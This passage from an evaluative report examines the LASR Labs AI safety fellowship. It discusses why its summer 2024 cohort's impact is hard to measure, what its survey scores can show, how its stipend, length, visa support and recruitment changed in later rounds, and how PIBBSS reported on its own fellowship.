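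Some benefits also reach people outside the programme, so they would not appear in a count of LASR's own alumni. One ARENA participant, for example, reported learning from a LASR team they met at LISA that was working on a very similar problem.

Whether employers could have found someone equally good is even harder to study. In a review of the field's shortages, Weronika Żurek suggested that the field most lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers, and estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If so, one more junior researcher adds less than a placement figure implies. But the supply in 2026 is a poor guide to how easily employers could fill a post in late 2024, when the summer cohort was looking for work.

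### Why one cohort could not settle it

Even a well-run comparison would be inconclusive with 16 participants. Suppose 14 of them (88%) were working in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 10 of 16 applicants (63%) who narrowly missed a place. A difference of 25 percentage points would be an excellent result for the programme, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +54 points, so the data would be consistent with no effect.

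A study would need about 43 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. For a smaller effect, such as raising the share from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 in each group, which is more than 12 cohorts the size of this one. Regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it relies mainly on applicants close to the cutoff. An inconclusive result would mean that the study was too small to show whether the programme had worked.

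The auditor therefore proposed combining data from many programmes. That could show whether such programmes help the people who narrowly get in, but it would provide much less evidence about LASR Labs, and almost none about its summer 2024 cohort.

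## Judging what changed: participant feedback and later rounds

Participants who answered the organisers' survey rated the summer 2024 round very highly. LASR Labs published two scores from that survey in October 2024. Its calls for summer 2025, summer 2026 and winter 2027 contain no feedback scores, so outsiders can't tell whether participants liked the later rounds more or less. For those rounds, LASR Labs extended the programme by a week, offered a stipend and increasingly asked for experience. It has explained only a few of the changes.

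### What the scores can show

LASR Labs reported a mean likelihood to recommend the programme of 9.25 out of 10 and a net promoter score (NPS) of +75. An NPS treats people who answer 9 or 10 as promoters, people who answer 7 or 8 as neutral and people who answer 0 to 6 as detractors:

$$\text{NPS} = 100 \times \frac{\text{promoters} - \text{detractors}}{\text{respondents}}$$

The NPS can therefore range from −100 to +100. If 12 people replied, nine of them promoters and three neutral, the NPS would be 100 × 9/12 = +75. Six tens, three nines and three eights would give that NPS and a mean rating of exactly 9.25.

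LASR Labs didn't say how many people replied. If only participants answered, and there were 16 of them, then 4, 8, 12 or 16 people replied, because no other number up to 16 could produce both scores, even allowing for rounding.

The number of replies matters because people who dislike a programme may not bother with its survey. Suppose 12 of the 16 replied as in the example above. The NPS for the whole cohort would be +81 if the other four were all promoters, but only +31 if they were all detractors. The published scores don't rule out an unhappy respondent, since ten tens, an eight and a three would give the same mean of 9.25 and NPS of +75. With 12 replies, one person answering 8 instead of 9 would lower the NPS from +75 to +67, so a small difference from another round would mean very little.

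Respondents also answered early, since LASR Labs published the scores within weeks of the programme ending, before it could report any acceptances. The scores are decent evidence that participants thought their three months were well spent, but they can't show whether the programme helped anyone's career, because most participants had barely had time to find out.

### What participants praised

The same post included three unsigned testimonials. One participant praised a "very hands-on" supervisor and said the programme had given them confidence in their ability to do research. Another credited the organisers with finding excellent mentors and introducing the main ideas in the first week. Two said the projects were well scoped, two praised working in a team and two praised the shared office at LISA. One thought teamwork had made the research faster and said they planned to work full-time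 on AI safety.

LASR Labs chose these comments to attract applicants, so the lack of criticism is not informative. The topics of praise are a little more informative. Participants wrote about supervisors, projects, colleagues and the office, and none mentioned the career coaching, reading groups or optional machine-learning sessions.

Some of the credit belongs to LISA. PIBBSS ran its own fellowship there that summer, and its fellows also liked being surrounded by people "working intensely on interesting things", as participants in almost any programme in the building might have.

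One of the cohort's papers provides some evidence beyond the recruitment post. In it, McKee-Reid and colleagues thanked eight people by name for feedback, including Carson Denison, whose experiment they had adapted, and Ollie Jaffe, apparently the Oliver Jaffe whom AI Safety Hub listed as a participant in 2023. So at least one team got comments from well-placed researchers outside the programme. But acknowledgements are polite by convention, and these don't show whether the organisers made the introductions.

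### How the terms changed

The largest changes came between the first round and the second. The table compares what LASR Labs offered in its calls for those two rounds and for the latest round, winter 2027.

| | Summer 2024 | Spring 2025 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Stipend | none mentioned | £11,000 | £15,000 |
| Other support | travel, weekday lunch and dinner | travel, food, office space | flights, food, office space |
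| Projects to assess in the first week | about 12 | "a handful" | "a handful" |
| Team size | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Visas | letters of recommendation | "support with visas" | support under a named visa scheme |
| Optional machine-learning sessions | listed | not listed | not listed |

The extra week went to research, which rose from 11 weeks to 12. A team of three working for 12 weeks still puts in fewer person-weeks (36) than a team of four working for 11 (44).

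The stipend is harder to compare because no public source shows whether the 2024 cohort received one. LASR Labs promised only travel and meals when it advertised that round. Open Philanthropy made the grant described in *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* in the same month as the application deadline, so the organisers could have added a stipend after advertising. At the later rate of £11,000, 16 stipends would have cost £176,000, well within the £230,010 awarded, but the grant may also have paid for later rounds. When Robertson advertised the spring 2025 round as "paid (£11k)", she didn't say whether this was new.

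From spring 2025, the stipend also sets a minimum cost of £11,000 per place, or £15,000 in winter 2027, before any spending on food, desks, supervisors or staff. There is no equivalent minimum for summer 2024.

### Changes the organisers explained

AI Safety Hub said the 2023 round was unpaid because it lacked money. This is the only time the organisers have given a reason for a pay arrangement. LASR Labs hasn't said why it introduced the stipend, though having more money would be a natural explanation.

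Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia had begun to work with experienced professionals as well as students because ChatGPT and similar systems had drawn more professionals into AI safety, which had been a small niche a few years earlier. Hardie said LASR Labs in particular aimed to find very talented people who could contribute quickly, generally with a background in AI research.

The advertisements moved gradually in the same direction. For spring 2025, LASR Labs still asked for "at least some machine learning experience" and set no fixed requirements, but in a message about the same round, Robertson asked for about two years in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job. By summer 2025, LASR Labs wanted machine learning engineering experience and an ability to explain how a project would have an impact. In *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, Nawab (2026) described the programme as being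 for people ready to move from learning about AI safety to contributing to it.

The programme was still open to beginners. LASR Labs wrote in its call for winter 2027 applicants that past participants had ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google, and included people with doctorates in physics or chemistry who had never worked directly on AI safety.

Hardie also gave the only public figure for applications, about 500 for a round that had just closed. That round was probably summer 2025, because most papers from the previous round had not yet appeared. If it had 12 to 16 places, LASR Labs accepted about 3% of applicants. Summer 2024 may have been much less competitive, since the programme had a new name and hadn't advertised a stipend.

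The selection process hardly changed. Hardie described the same three stages as the summer 2024 call: a CV and a few written answers, then a compulsory coding test, then an interview. The amount of reading had changed, however, and LASR Labs had hired contractors to help with the first stage. Hardie said this made it more manageable but still slow.

The move towards experienced recruits makes it hard to judge the other changes by results. An engineer with ten years of experience will probably produce a better paper and find a job more easily than a recent graduate, whatever the programme does. If later cohorts publish more at main conferences, the reason could be the extra week, better supervision or stronger applicants. The stipend adds to the problem, because it lets in people who couldn't have afforded three unpaid months in London. Hardie also mentioned that some people had done both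 LASR Labs and Arcadia's separate taskforce for engineers, so a successful placement may not be due to one programme alone.

### Changes visible only in the calls

LASR Labs gave no reason for lengthening the programme, allowing teams of three or cutting the number of projects that participants assess. It continued to describe the first week as training in choosing projects, and in the winter 2027 call it argued at more length that this choice matters, writing that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance. That is a reason to spend a week choosing, but it doesn't explain why participants should assess a handful of projects rather than 12. The published feedback doesn't explain this either, since the participants who mentioned the projects or the first week praised them.

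In October 2024, LASR Labs dropped the optional sessions on machine learning and pair programming from its list of support. By the summer 2025 call, workshops on writing, engineering and research had replaced reading groups. LASR Labs added guidance on automating research workflows in the call for summer 2026, and for winter 2027 it named automated research skills as a reason to apply. These lists only give examples of the support, so the older sessions may have continued informally. If AI now does part of the research, later papers will be weaker evidence of what three or four people can do in 12 weeks, and harder to compare with the 2024 papers.

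LASR Labs gradually offered more help with visas. In 2024, participants without the right to work in the UK had to get their own visas, though LASR Labs offered letters of recommendation. It promised "support" for spring 2025, and by 2026 it specified the visa route, Government Authorised Exchange, a British scheme for temporary placements. This may have made it easier for strong candidates from abroad to accept a place, which is another reason to expect later cohorts to differ from the first.

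LASR Labs also narrowed the stated purpose of its research. In spring 2024 it asked only that papers contribute to AI safety. By October it said its purpose was to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and in 2026 it wrote that every project would aim to reduce existential risk and address a concrete threat. It didn't say whether the new description would have ruled out any 2024 projects.

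Stefan Heimersheim, who supervised two of the 2024 papers, was still supervising in 2026. By then Satvik Golechha, a co-author of the absorption paper, had become a supervisor, as had Felix Hofstätter, a 2023 participant who now works at Apollo Research. LASR Labs has given this little emphasis in its calls for applications, although a former participant returning to supervise is one of the better signs that a programme can help to produce senior researchers. Hofstätter's return is not a result of the summer 2024 cohort.

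### How PIBBSS reported on the same summer

PIBBSS was much more open about its 2024 fellowship. In its retrospective, it said it had moved to London and extended the residency to three months. It had also hired a programme director, and it reported that people responded well. It had dropped the closing retreat because its budget was tight, and it admitted that it had underestimated the value of a clean ending. It planned to bring the retreat back if it could afford to.

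It also published response counts, which LASR Labs left out. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. These results are less impressive than a mean of 9.25, but readers can see how few people answered.

PIBBSS then listed what needed improvement: a more cohesive cohort, more structured support after the fellowship and more technical help with experiments. Its plans for 2025 included better support for research and for former fellows, but nothing specific for cohesion, except perhaps the retreat. A reader could check a year later whether PIBBSS had done what it planned. LASR Labs may have made its changes just as carefully, but it has published no list of problems to check them against.

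PIBBSS's retrospective is partly an advertisement. It opens with an invitation to apply for 2025 and gives no overall score from the fellows. PIBBSS also claims that some career changes wouldn't have happened without the fellowship, but offers no comparison group. It does name all 12 fellows and describe what each worked on, including preliminary projects. PIBBSS reserved the full version for funders.
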